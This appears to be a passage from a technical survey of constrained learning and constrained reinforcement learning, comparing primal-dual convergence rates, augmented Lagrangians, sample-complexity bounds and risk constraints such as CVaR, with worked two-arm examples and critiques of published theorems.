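RPG-PD, one of that paper's two algorithms, regularises both the policy and the multiplier. Its distance from the regularised solution shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ητ per round, down to a small floor. For a final accuracy of ε, the proof sets η on the order of ε⁴ and τ on the order of ε², so the algorithm needs about 1/(ητ) rounds, or 1/ε⁶.

OPG-PD dampens the oscillation by looking ahead, without regularisation. In each round it takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient for the real step. It converges much faster, but only if every optimal policy visits the states with the same frequencies and the agent can start in any state. The second condition is a coverage assumption, and the two-state agent that always starts in L violates it.

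The table below compares the proven rates for a final policy that is within ε of both the best reward and the limits. It omits constants, and it omits logarithmic factors unless the whole rate is logarithmic.

| Method | Policy updates needed | Effect of halving ε | Constraints | Coverage assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD (2023) | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times the work | one | no |
| OPG-PD (2023) | log²(1/ε) | slight increase | one | yes |
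| Müller and colleagues (2024) | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | several | no |
| Lu and colleagues (2026), inner problem solved accurately | 1/ε² | 4 times | several | no |
| Same, one policy step per round | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | several | no |
| Same, one step after a good start | 1/ε³·⁵ | about 11 times | several | no |

Lu and colleagues list RPG-PD as needing coverage, but the 2023 paper's result assumes only Slater's condition. They object that OPG-PD's rate depends on constants that could be arbitrarily large, so the logarithm alone is a poor guide to the actual running time.

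The 2023 paper describes its extension to several constraints as straightforward. Müller and colleagues disagree, because the proof for one constraint doesn't carry over. They instead let each multiplier range up to a value λ_max far above its optimum. If a policy exceeded one limit by ε, raising that multiplier to λ_max would change the Lagrangian by about λ_max × ε. Near a solution, such a change can't be large, so ε must be small for each constraint separately. The wide range slows the algorithm, and their result covers only tasks with a fixed number of steps.

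Lu and colleagues exploit the fact that the multipliers move slowly. If a multiplier barely changes between rounds, the previous policy is already close to the new maximiser, and one more step keeps it close. Starting with an accurate policy improves the rate from 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε³·⁵. With K steps per round, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, so two steps reduce it to 2.75 and three to about 2.4.

The algorithm fixes the final multipliers, solves for the policy again, and returns that policy instead of the one from the last round. This works only because entropy makes the maximiser unique.

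In Lu and colleagues' bandit test, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while their method converged to the optimum with no violation. In the 2023 paper's tests, oscillation also left the standard method's final policy in violation. The final policies of OPG-PD and RPG-PD both met the constraint, though RPG-PD's reward was slightly lower because of its regularisation. PID Lagrangian also avoided the oscillation, but its reward was far from optimal. All these tests used small problems. The rates in the table also assume exact policy evaluation, and results for neural networks or other restricted policy classes need further conditions on approximation errors.

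Müller and colleagues extend their method to an unknown environment and prove that its strong regret over K episodes grows no faster than K^0.93, up to constants and logarithms. The share of episodes with a violation of at least ε is then at most about K^−0.07/ε, so it eventually goes to zero. No earlier efficient primal-dual method had such a guarantee, but the decline is extremely slow. Ignoring constants, it would take on the order of 10²⁸ episodes to guarantee that at most 10% have a violation of 0.1 or more. Their simulation would have had to run for very many episodes before the step size and regularisation prescribed by the theorem helped, so they tuned both by experiment and got much better results than the bound suggests. Linear-programming methods achieve a strong regret of about K^0.5, but they don't scale to large problems.

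### The augmented Lagrangian

Another way to add curvature is to penalise the square of the violation. If a model exceeds a limit by x, the ordinary Lagrangian adds λx to the objective. The augmented Lagrangian adds

λx + αx² if x ≥ −λ/(2α), and −λ²/(4α) otherwise,

where α is a positive weight. The second case prevents the squared term from penalising a model for having plenty of slack.

If the objective loss for the two arms is 1 − p, and λ and α are both 1, the augmented Lagrangian is 0.5 + (p − 0.5)². Its only minimum is at the correct policy, p = 0.5. Lowering λ to 0.9 moves the minimum only to p = 0.55.

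The augmented Lagrangian can also close a duality gap. When the decision-maker had to commit permanently to one arm, the gap under the ordinary Lagrangian was 0.5. With λ = 0, the augmented Lagrangian is 1 for arm B and 0.25α for arm A. At α = 4 the two are equal and the dual value matches the true optimum, so the gap is zero. For any larger α, the feasible arm B is the only minimiser.

*AL-CoLe* (2025) applies this to constrained learning. Strong duality holds under fairly mild conditions: continuous, bounded losses, an objective that is bounded below, a closed set of parameters, and a bounded set of nearly feasible parameters with good objective values. No class of idealised functions is involved, so the approximation error ν disappears. With probability at least 1 − (2m + 1)δ, the solution of the sampled problem exceeds no limit by more than ζ, and its objective is within

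(2 + Δ_λ)ζ + Δ_α m ζ²

of P*, where Δ_λ and Δ_α are the larger values of the multiplier sum and of α in the exact and sampled problems. The paper concludes that these problems are PACC learnable, without the fixed extra error of near-PACC learning.

That conclusion depends on the multipliers and α staying bounded as the sample grows. In the earlier counterexample to the sample rule, the better of two models almost always exceeded a sampled limit by a tiny amount. As the sample grows, this excess shrinks, and the multiplier or α needed to rule that model out increases. The bound therefore never shrinks to zero, consistent with the rule's persistent error of 1/16.

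To ensure that finite multipliers exist, *AL-CoLe* also assumes that, at the solution, the losses and networks are twice differentiable, the constraints have linearly independent derivatives, and the Lagrangian has positive curvature in every direction that doesn't change the active constraints. The curvature condition can fail even for very simple networks. In f(x) = abx, doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged, so the Lagrangian is flat in that direction.

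The paper's algorithm alternates between training the network on the augmented Lagrangian and updating the multipliers, and it raises α from time to time. If the dual values converge to the optimum and α is slightly larger than it needs to be, the networks become feasible on the sample in the limit. If the multipliers also stay bounded, the objective converges to the best feasible value. The margin in α avoids ties like the one between A and B at α = 4. The error in each round's minimisation must also shrink to zero, which requires finding increasingly exact global minima of a non-convex function. The theorem gives no rate, so the paper's claim that any stopping point yields a near-optimal model is too strong.

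The experiment is more encouraging. On COMPAS, with counterfactual fairness constraints, the augmented method had much smoother multipliers than the ordinary one. Its final network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary method's, and flipping the recorded gender changed its prediction in 1.5% of cases, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary method's. A network drawn at random from those the ordinary method produced did about as well as the augmented method's final network, so the ordinary method's problem was its final network. Elenter and colleagues, using the same data and the same kind of constraint, had found little difference between the final network and a random draw. When a method oscillates, a good final network in one experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the final network will be good in the next.

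### Adjusting the multipliers during use

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the oscillation and make it part of the deployed system. In their method, state augmentation, the policy receives the current multipliers as an additional input. During training, it learns to maximise the Lagrangian for every set of multipliers it might encounter. During use, the system measures how much of each required reward the agent has collected over a short period and updates the multipliers accordingly:

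λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η × (average reward i in the period − requirement i)).

The multiplier tracks past shortfalls. In the two-region problem, when the agent neglects one region for long enough, that region's multiplier rises above the others and the agent goes there. In the published run, the probability of staying in the first region jumped from 0 to 1 as its multiplier crossed 1. No single policy met the requirements, but on average the agent spent exactly the required third of its time in the region.

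The theorem assumes bounded rewards, Slater's condition, unbiased measurements in each period, and a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for the current multipliers. Under these assumptions, the long-run average of each reward meets its requirement with probability 1. The expected long-run objective is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size and B bounds how far a reward can be from its requirement. In the two-arm example, B is 0.5, so a step size of 0.4 puts the expected objective at most 0.05 below the optimum.

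Ordinary primal-dual methods can also satisfy constraints on average if they keep training during deployment, but they have to relearn the policy after every switch. In a run of 400,000 short episodes on the same problem, the multiplier crossed 1 at around episode 382,000, but the policy did not change until about 8,000 episodes later. State augmentation avoids this delay because the policy has already learned what to do at each multiplier. In a larger test with four regions and requirements of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

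The guarantee covers a long period of use as a whole, not each part of it. If the two-arm system starts with λ = 0 and a step size of 0.4, it picks A in each of the first five rounds, so a user who stops there has an average cost of 1. Over 1,000 rounds, the same initial excess raises the average by 0.0025. However, a company that restarts the system for every new customer would repeat that excess each time.

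The system also has to measure the constrained quantities while it runs. A robot can measure where it spends its time, but a bank learns only months or years later which borrowers fail to repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The bank therefore can't update a multiplier for error rates after each decision.

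## Limited policy classes and finite data in reinforcement learning

In the two-arm problem, banning randomisation creates a duality gap of 0.5. The best feasible policy is then "always B", with a reward of 0, while the best dual bound remains 0.5.

The exact duality theorem for CMDPs assumes that the agent can use any stochastic policy, but few real controllers or neural networks can represent every such policy. The agent also has to learn how its environment behaves from finite experience. Both limitations weaken the guarantees, and the second can cause violations during training.

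### Deterministic policies in continuous spaces

Deterministic policies are attractive where safety matters, because operators often can't accept a machine that acts at random. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* proves that using only such policies causes no duality gap if states and actions are continuous, Slater's condition holds and the process is non-atomic, meaning that no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. A robot whose position always includes some random disturbance meets this last condition.

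The disturbance replaces the coin toss, as the irrelevant number x did in supervised learning. The robot can go left at a fork if its sideways position is below a cut-off and right otherwise, and a suitable cut-off produces any desired ratio of left to right turns. In the original two-arm problem, every decision looks the same, so a deterministic policy must always make the same choice.

The usual argument from occupancy measures fails for deterministic policies, so the proof uses the returns instead. In a non-atomic CMDP, deterministic policies achieve exactly the same combinations of objective and constraint returns as the full set of policies, and the set of these combinations is convex. The straight-line argument from the exact theorem therefore applies.

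This depends on very fine distinctions between states. The gap could return if a sensor rounds the position to a few values, or if the controller is smooth and can't switch at a sharp cut-off. Finding the best deterministic policy in finite CMDPs is also NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

An agent can also vary its actions without randomness. If the two-arm problem continues forever with γ = 0.9 and a discounted cost limit of 5, a deterministic agent that counts its steps can alternate between B and A, starting with B. Its discounted cost and reward are then both 4.74, and other sequences come closer to 5.

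### What a network policy can lose

A neural network can represent only some stochastic policies. Paternain and colleagues measure this limitation with a number ε. For every policy, some setting of the network's parameters must produce action probabilities whose absolute differences from the policy's add up to at most ε in every state. With ε = 0.01, the network may shift up to half a percentage point of probability from one action to another in each state.

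Small deviations can build up, because one different action may lead to a different state, where the agent then collects different rewards. Discounting limits the total effect, and the two occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). As in supervised learning, the rest of the proof tightens every requirement to leave room for this error. If P* is the optimum over all policies and D the dual value over networks, the theorem states that

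P* − (B₀ + ΛB) × ε/(1 − γ) ≤ D ≤ P*.

B₀ is the largest possible size of the objective reward in one step, B is the corresponding maximum for the constraint rewards, and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers in the tightened problem. If B₀, B and Λ are all 1, ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the dual value is at most 0.2 below the optimum.

The formula is correct for returns expressed as discounted averages, which range from 0 to 1 if the rewards do. Paternain and colleagues state it for discounted totals, which require another factor of 1/(1 − γ). In the two-state example, suppose each step in L earns a reward of 1 and the cost limit is too loose to matter. The best policy never leaves L and collects 10. If the software must give every action a probability of at least 0.005, then ε is 0.01 and the best achievable total is 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005), or 9.57. The dual value can't exceed that total, so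 it is at least 0.43 below the optimum. With Λ = 0, the published formula allows a difference of only 0.1, while the corrected one allows 1.

The bound can become too loose to be useful for long tasks, even when returns are expressed as averages. In the numerical example, raising γ to 0.99 increases the bound from 0.2 to 2, which is twice the range of possible returns.

Paternain and colleagues concede that most policies in common use are not universal, because the network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. For example, a robot might need to pass an obstacle on the left and on the right equally often. A bell curve can cover either one side or both sides and the obstacle between them. The ε for such policies is therefore about 1 at best, and the theorem gives no useful bound.

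The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the network can satisfy the constraints. If no parameter setting is feasible, the tightened problem has no solution either, Λ is infinite, and the inequality holds trivially. As in the exact theorem, the bound is on the dual value, so a network whose value is close to the optimum may still violate a constraint.

### Policy-class bias in last-iterate theorems

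Guarantees for the final policy are more sensitive to the policy class. Many of them use log-linear policies, in which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(φ(s, a)·ω), where φ is a fixed list of features and ω holds the adjustable weights. In each round, the algorithm computes an ideal update and then approximates it with a policy of this form. The policy-class bias is the error that remains even with the best weights, so more data or training cannot remove it.

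*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2024) contains an inequality that shows how this error accumulates. Let Φ be the squared distance between the current policy and multiplier and the regularised solution, η the step size, τ the strength of the regularisation and b the bias. Leaving out the terms for sampling error and step size, each round gives

new Φ ≤ (1 − ητ) × old Φ + η√b.

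The two effects balance at Φ = √b/τ, and the guarantee can't improve beyond that point. Since Φ is a squared distance, an accuracy of ε requires Φ to be about ε². The bias b must then be of order ε⁶ if τ is of order ε, or of order ε⁸ if τ is of order ε², as in RPG-PD.

Lu and colleagues published a comparison of last-iterate theorems in October 2026. Their own theorem requires a bias of order ε⁴, where ε is the target accuracy, and the most demanding theorem requires ε¹⁶. For a target accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constants, the bias must be near 10⁻⁴ for the first theorem and 10⁻¹⁶ for the second. The latter is about the size of the rounding error in double-precision arithmetic. These exponents are only a rough guide, because some papers square the error in their definition of bias and others don't. But even the mildest requirement becomes 10⁻⁸ for a target of 0.01, which would be hard for a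 developer to verify for a large network because the true action values are unknown.

Two of the listed theorems also assume Fisher non-degeneracy, which means that every small change in the parameters alters the policy at some minimum rate. Lu and colleagues point out that log-linear policies don't satisfy this assumption. A policy that scores actions with the network f(x) = abx doesn't satisfy it either, because doubling a and halving b leaves the policy unchanged.

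*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement for log-linear policies. Adding the same number to the scores of all actions in a state leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the features only need to capture differences between actions. If two actions are worth 7.3 and 7.1 in one state and 2.3 and 2.1 in another, the features need to represent the difference of 0.2 but not the overall level. Any remaining bias still adds an error in every round, and the assumption must hold for the worst state and action, not just on average.

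### Guarantees with neural critics

Most of these algorithms combine an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates how much reward and cost will follow each action. For a long time, the best guarantees for CMDPs assumed a linear critic, while practitioners mostly used neural networks.

Naskar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, closed much of this gap for tasks whose reward and cost are long-run averages per step. After about T environment steps, their bounds on lost reward and constraint violation are of order 1/√T, plus approximation errors for the policy and the critic. The best earlier bound with a neural critic was of order 1/T^(1/4). If we ignore constants, logarithms and the approximation errors, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps under the new bound and 100 million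 under the old one.

A critic trained only briefly has a systematic error, but training it for long enough in every round uses too many samples. Naskar and Aggarwal therefore start from the result of a short run and add a random correction. With probability 1/2, the correction is the difference between the results of a run twice as long and the short run. With probability 1/4, it is the difference between the results of a run four times as long and one twice as long, and so on up to a maximum length. They divide each difference by its probability, so that the corrected result equals that of the longest run on average. The expected number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the longest run's length.

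The assumptions are the main limitation:

- The critic's activation function must be smooth, which excludes the popular ReLU because of its kink.
- The critic's weights must stay within a fixed distance of their random starting values. The algorithm moves them back whenever they leave this region.
- Every policy must eventually be able to reach every state from every other state.
- Some policy within the chosen class must satisfy the constraint with a margin, and the algorithm uses a known value for that margin.

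The second assumption puts the critic in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a wide network stays close to its initialisation and its output is almost linear in its weights. The critic therefore learns only how to weight a large set of features fixed by its random initialisation, whereas networks in practice also learn new features. If the initial features describe the costs poorly, the resulting error stays in the bound however long training lasts.

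The third assumption excludes the two-state example, where the agent can never leave R. It also excludes a robot that can damage itself beyond repair, and preventing such damage is a common reason for having a safety constraint.

Even under these assumptions, the bounds apply to the average over all policies in the training run, not to the final policy, which may be well over the limit while others are below it.

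### The price of allowing no violation

Suppose now that the agent can represent every policy but doesn't know the transition probabilities. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* studies this case with a simulator that the learner can query for the next state after any action in any state. With S states and A actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of queries is of order

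SA / [(1 − γ)³ε²] if the policy may exceed the limit by ε, and

SA / [(1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²] if it may not exceed the limit at all.

ζ is again the Slater constant, the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. The ratio of the two expressions is 1/m², where m = (1 − γ)ζ is the margin as a share of the largest possible return. The table shows the result for 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible return. Since the formulas omit constants, only the comparisons between the numbers are meaningful.

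| Margin m | Violation up to ε allowed | No violation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 million | 200 million |
| 5% | 50 million | 20 billion |
| 0.5% | 50 million | 2 trillion |

The middle column doesn't depend on the margin because the algorithm may loosen the limit slightly, which creates a margin. If no violation is allowed, the algorithm has to tighten the limit instead. Each unit of tightening can reduce the reward by up to about 1/m units, so the algorithm can tighten the limit by at most about mε if the reward is to stay within ε of the optimum. The learner must then estimate costs to within mε instead of ε. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so it increases by a factor of 1/m².

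No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, as a variant of the two-arm problem shows. Arm A has a reward of 1 and a cost of either 0.50 or 0.51, and the learner can't tell which. Arm B has no reward and a cost of 0.5 − ζ, and the cost limit is 0.5. To be safe, the learner must assume that A's cost is 0.51, so it can pick A with probability at most ζ/(ζ + 0.01). This is 98% when ζ = 0.5 but only 50% when ζ = 0.01. If A's cost is actually 0.50, the learner could have picked A every time, so the same uncertainty loses it 2% of the reward in the first case and half in the second.

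The algorithm needs a value for ζ. In a small simulated problem, it can estimate ζ to within a factor of two with on the order of SA/[(1 − γ)³ζ²] additional queries. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* states that ζ is hard to estimate in practice, but that any positive lower bound on it is enough. A developer who already knows one policy with a margin of 0.1 can use 0.1 as the bound, but will need more samples if the true margin is larger.

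For long-run average rewards, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also tightens the limit, by an amount proportional to εζ, and its sample size again grows with 1/(ε²ζ²).

### Several constraints at once

With d constraints, the sample bounds in the 2025 multi-constraint paper increase by a factor of d if small violations are allowed and by d³ if they aren't. Ten constraints would require ten or a thousand times as many samples as one, respectively. The Slater constant may also shrink, because a single policy must satisfy all the constraints with a margin.

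The factor of d³ probably exaggerates the difficulty. It comes from a step in the proof that places the possible multipliers on a grid and requires accurate estimates for every grid point at once. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d. Only the logarithm of that number enters the bound, but a later step squares it. The paper suggests that the result isn't optimal, because an earlier bound in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) grows only in proportion to d. However, that earlier bound is worse by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ignoring constants, the newer bound is better for up to three constraints and the older one for four or more.

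### One policy without violations

The sample sizes in the table apply to a mixture policy. The 2022 algorithm perturbs the rewards slightly so that every state has a single best action, which the proof requires. Each policy in the mixture is therefore deterministic, and a single policy drawn from it can still break the limit, as "always A" does in the two-arm problem.

Bai and colleagues avoid this in small problems by working with occupancy measures directly. They replace each requirement "at least 0" with "at least κ", where κ is a small positive number, run a primal-dual algorithm on the tightened problem, and average the occupancy measures from all rounds. Dividing the average by the time spent in each state gives a single policy. With a suitable κ, this policy violates no constraints, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε². The best earlier method without violations needed on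 the order of 1/ε⁵ samples, which for ε = 0.01 is a million times as many. The approach requires a simulator and one variable for every state-action pair, so it doesn't extend to large networks.

Without a simulator, the agent must reach a state before learning about it. Tran and colleagues prove a guarantee for the final policy in this setting. For small problems in which the actor has no approximation error, the number of episodes needed grows with 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε¹⁴ in the analysis by Müller and colleagues. Ignoring constants, this is a million episodes instead of 100 trillion at a target of ε = 0.1. For larger problems with a suitable linear structure, the bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. In a test on a synthetic problem of this type, the method was stable with regularisation and oscillated more without it.

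### Violations during learning

A policy that satisfies its constraints when training ends may have violated them many times before then. These violations harm nobody in a simulator, but a robot trained in a factory can hurt people before it learns to avoid them.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* proves that its algorithm returns a policy with no violation, even though the algorithm takes risks while learning. To encourage exploration, the algorithm subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of actions it has rarely tried, so the estimate may be lower than the true cost. The paper measures violation during learning by weak regret, so episodes below the limit can cancel out episodes above it.

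The returned policy is a mixture of the policies from all episodes, so its expected cost is the average of theirs. Its guarantee depends on the slack from a tightened limit offsetting the excess from exploration. Over K episodes, the total excess grows roughly with √K, while the total slack grows in proportion to K, so the slack eventually outweighs the excess.

Suppose an agent in the two-arm problem always picks A for 100 episodes and then plays a policy with a cost of 0.45 for 1,000 episodes. The first 100 episodes exceed the limit of 0.5 by a total of 50, and the later episodes offset this by staying below it by the same amount. The mixture therefore has an expected cost of exactly 0.5 and counts as feasible. But the agent exceeded the limit in each of its first 100 episodes, and a user who draws one policy from the mixture has a 1 in 11 chance of getting "always A".

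To limit violations in every episode, the agent needs some prior information about safety, because otherwise its first policy might break the limit. Researchers have assumed a known safe action for every state, costs that vary smoothly between similar states, or a complete policy known to be safe, along with its true cost. An agent with a safe policy can start with it and change it only as far as cautious cost estimates allow.

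The margin also affects the guarantee for DOPE, a 2022 method of this kind. Its bound on the total reward lost during learning is of order √(S²AH⁶K)/(b − c₀), where H is the number of steps per episode, b is the limit and c₀ is the cost of the known safe policy. If that policy's cost is 0.01 below the limit instead of 0.5, the bound is 50 times as large.

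## What an average constraint permits in single cases

A limit on expected cost does not determine how that cost is distributed across runs. Suppose an agent may cause at most 0.1 harmful events per run on average. One system causes a single event in every tenth run. Another causes 100 events in one run out of a thousand and none in the others. Both average 0.1 events per run, so both satisfy the constraint, and a training algorithm that uses only this average will not favor the first.

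The average does limit the chance of a bad run. Let X be the number of harmful events in a run and k any positive number. X is at least k in the runs with k or more events, and at least 0 in all others. The average is therefore at least k times the share of runs with k or more events, which gives Markov's inequality:

P(X ≥ k) ≤ E[X] / k.

If the average is 0.1 events per run, at most 10% of runs have any event, and at most 0.1% have 100 or more. The two systems reach these bounds exactly, so the average alone can't give tighter ones. In a million runs, the second system would have about 1,000 runs with 100 events each. The bounds also require that costs can't be negative. If safe runs could have negative costs that offset harm in other runs, the average would not limit the chance of a bad run.

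A developer who wants at most one run in a thousand to contain an event could limit the average to 0.001. That is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since the second system meets the same goal with an average 100 times as high.

### Harm late in a run

Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, as much as one at the start. If the limit on expected discounted cost is 0.1, an agent that is certain to cause a harmful event at step 230 is feasible, and so is an agent that causes one at every step from step 688 onwards.

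Markov's inequality has a discounted version. A run with an event at or before step T has a discounted cost of at least γᵀ, so for a limit β,

P(event by step T) ≤ β / γᵀ.

For β = 0.1, the bound allows a 27% chance of an event by step 100, and from step 230 on it is above 1 and so rules out nothing. Discounting is appropriate if each run really has a 1% chance of ending after every step, because few runs would reach step 300. For a machine that runs all day, the developer would do better to add up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps.

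### The price of stricter limits

Stricter requirements limit the distribution of costs, not just its average. In the two-arm problem, where the reward equals the probability p of picking arm A, they have the following effect.

| Requirement | Largest feasible p |
|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost above 0.5 in at most 10% of plays | 0.1 |
| Average cost over the worst 10% of plays at most 0.5 | 0.05 |
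| Cost at most 0.5 in every play | 0 |

The second row is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation: P(loss > c) ≤ α. This is also an average constraint, because the probability is the average of a second loss that equals 1 when the original loss exceeds c and 0 otherwise. The theory of average constraints with non-convex losses therefore applies. The requirement to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability was a chance constraint. In a longer task, the state has to record whether a violation has already happened, so that only the first one counts.

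As with error rates, gradient descent needs a smoothed version of this loss. A chance constraint also doesn't account for the size of a violation. If at most 1% of runs may contain a harmful event, a system with 100 events in one run of a thousand passes, while a system with single events in more than 1% of runs fails. According to Boero and colleagues, chance constraints are natural in applications such as portfolio optimisation, where a small probability of violation is part of the model. They add that the sampling methods for such problems require that probability to be above zero.

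### Averages over the worst cases

A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, accounts for the size of violations. The two systems have the following CVaR values.

| Share of worst runs | One event in every tenth run | 100 events in one run of a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 |

The developer has to choose a small enough share, because at 10% the two systems still look the same. For equal α and c, a CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint, because if more than a share α of cases exceeded c, the average over the worst share α would also exceed c.

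In practice, developers can use the formula

CVaR(Z) = minimum over W of W + E[max(Z − W, 0)] / α,

where Z is the loss and the best W is the level that separates the worst cases from the rest. With W as one more variable to train, the CVaR limit becomes an average constraint. The price is data as well as performance: a sample of 10,000 cases contains only about 100 of the worst 1%.

### When risk constraints keep strong duality

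*Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis, 2023) states that problems with CVaR constraints have no duality gap under the same conditions as problems with average constraints. Slater's condition must hold, no single input may have positive probability, and the class of functions must be decomposable. The losses may be non-convex or discontinuous.

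The theorem is false in this form, and a version of the two-arm problem is a counterexample. Suppose every decision comes with an irrelevant number x, uniform between 0 and 1, and a rule assigns A or B to each x. The constraint is that the average cost over the worst 10% of decisions must be at most 0.5. The best rule that satisfies it picks A for 5% of the values of x and earns 0.05. The Lagrangian is 1 − 0.5λ for "always A" and 0.5λ for "always B", and the larger of these is at least 0.5 for every λ. The dual bound is therefore at least 0.5 and the gap at least 0.45, although all the stated conditions hold.

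The earlier argument for averages worked because using A on half the inputs and B on the other half halves the average cost. But the CVaR stays at 1, because the worst 10% of decisions all still use A.

The 2023 result relied on an earlier version of Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2022), *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming*. The current version of that paper adds a step that it describes as indispensable, and it announces counterexamples for simpler models. It splits the information behind each decision into two parts, H and U. The loss is first averaged over U for each value of H, and the risk measure then applies across the values of H. Strong duality holds for any finite-valued convex risk measure, including CVaR, under three main conditions:

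- Slater's condition holds.
- For any given H, no single value of U has positive probability.
- The policies are decomposable or "densely decomposable". The second, weaker property admits continuous or smooth policies and some neural networks of fixed size.

The theorem excludes value at risk, the loss level that only a share α of cases exceeds, because value at risk is not convex. A developer can still impose the same requirement as a chance constraint, which limits an average.

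In the two-arm problem, H could be the customer and U a fresh random number for each play. The rule "pick A if U is below 0.5" gives every customer an average cost of 0.5. The CVaR across customers and the reward are then both 0.5, and the gap disappears. But half of all plays still have a cost of 1. The theorem covers a limit on the average cost for the worst-off customers, which protects less than a limit on the cost of the worst plays.

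A developer can remove the gap for the worst plays by fixing W in the CVaR formula, solving the resulting average-constrained problem, and repeating this for other values of W. With W = 0, the constraint in the example becomes p/0.1 ≤ 0.5, which gives the correct p = 0.05.

CMDPs have a further difficulty, because an occupancy measure doesn't determine how costs are distributed over runs. In the two-state example, the agent that moves with probability 1/11 at each step has the same occupancy measure, and so the same average cost, as the one that tosses a coin at the start. But the cost exceeds 8 in 17% of the first agent's runs and 50% of the second's. The duality proof for CMDPs uses only occupancy measures, so it doesn't extend to limits on bad runs. Such limits can be expressed as averages if the state includes the elapsed time and the cost so far, but this makes the problem much larger.

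### Limits on each input

A limit can also apply to each input separately. For a chatbot that samples its answers, this could mean that the average harm of its answers to each prompt is at most c. A stricter limit requires the harm of every answer to be at most c "with probability one", meaning that the answers that exceed c have a total probability of zero. The policy p = 0.5 satisfies the limit on average harm when c = 0.5, but not the stricter limit.

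When costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means that the cost is zero with probability one. Developers could therefore write the strictest requirement as an average constraint with a limit of 0. But no policy can have an expected cost below 0, so Slater's condition fails. If the constraint is met only to within a tolerance ε, Markov's inequality guarantees only that harmful events occur in at most a share ε of runs. For some tasks, no policy can meet the requirement. For example, if a gust of wind can have any strength, every policy for a drone has some chance of a crash.

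Chamon and Ribeiro's definition of PACC learning includes pointwise constraints. The learned model must satisfy ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ c, with no tolerance, on a set of cases that has probability at least 1 − ε. On the remaining cases, the loss may be as large as the loss function allows. The developer requires the limit to hold with probability one, but the guarantee has the form of a chance constraint. With ε = 0.001 and a million conversations a day, up to about 1,000 could break the limit every day, possibly all from the same small group of users.

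Pointwise constraints also require the network to approximate the ideal function more closely. Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem for pointwise constraints requires an error of at most ν at every input, whereas for average constraints the error only has to be small on average. If the ideal function jumps from 0 to 1, a continuous network will have an error of at least 0.5 at some input, even if its average error is tiny.

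Their census experiment, which aimed for income predictions that don't depend on gender, compared the two kinds of constraint. For each person, the constraint set a limit of 0.001 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the predictions with the recorded gender and with the opposite one.

| Training | Test predictions that change when gender is reversed |
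|---|---|
| No constraint | about 8% |
| Average divergence at most 0.0005 | 0.2% |
| Divergence at most 0.001 for each person | 0.1% |

The pointwise constraint did best, but the average constraint also removed nearly all of the problem. The figures count changed predictions, which is an easier test than the constraint. If reversing the gender moved a predicted probability from 60% to 90%, the divergence would be about 0.31, far over the limit, but the classifier would still predict the same class. Chamon and Ribeiro also concede that a developer can easily make a classifier ignore gender in such simple cases by masking it in the training data, although this can create other fairness problems.

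Each training case has its own multiplier, and almost 96% of the multipliers were zero after training, so the constraint affected the solution for only about 4% of people. The people with the largest multipliers, for whom insensitivity to gender was hardest to achieve, were more often married, non-white and born outside the United States.

### Everywhere Learning

Boero and colleagues' *Everywhere Learning* further develops the theory of pointwise constraints, partly because more violations can go unnoticed under average constraints when there are several of them. If half of the users suffer only one kind of harm and the other half only another, both averages may be within their limits even though every user's experience exceeds one of those limits.

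The theory treats the multiplier as a function λ(z) of the case z. It is large where relaxing the constraint would improve the objective considerably and such cases are rare. If the optimal multiplier never exceeds a number Γ, the dual value computed from the sample is, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, within

2ζ₀ + Γζ

of the true dual value, where ζ₀ and ζ are the uniform-convergence errors of the objective and the constraint.

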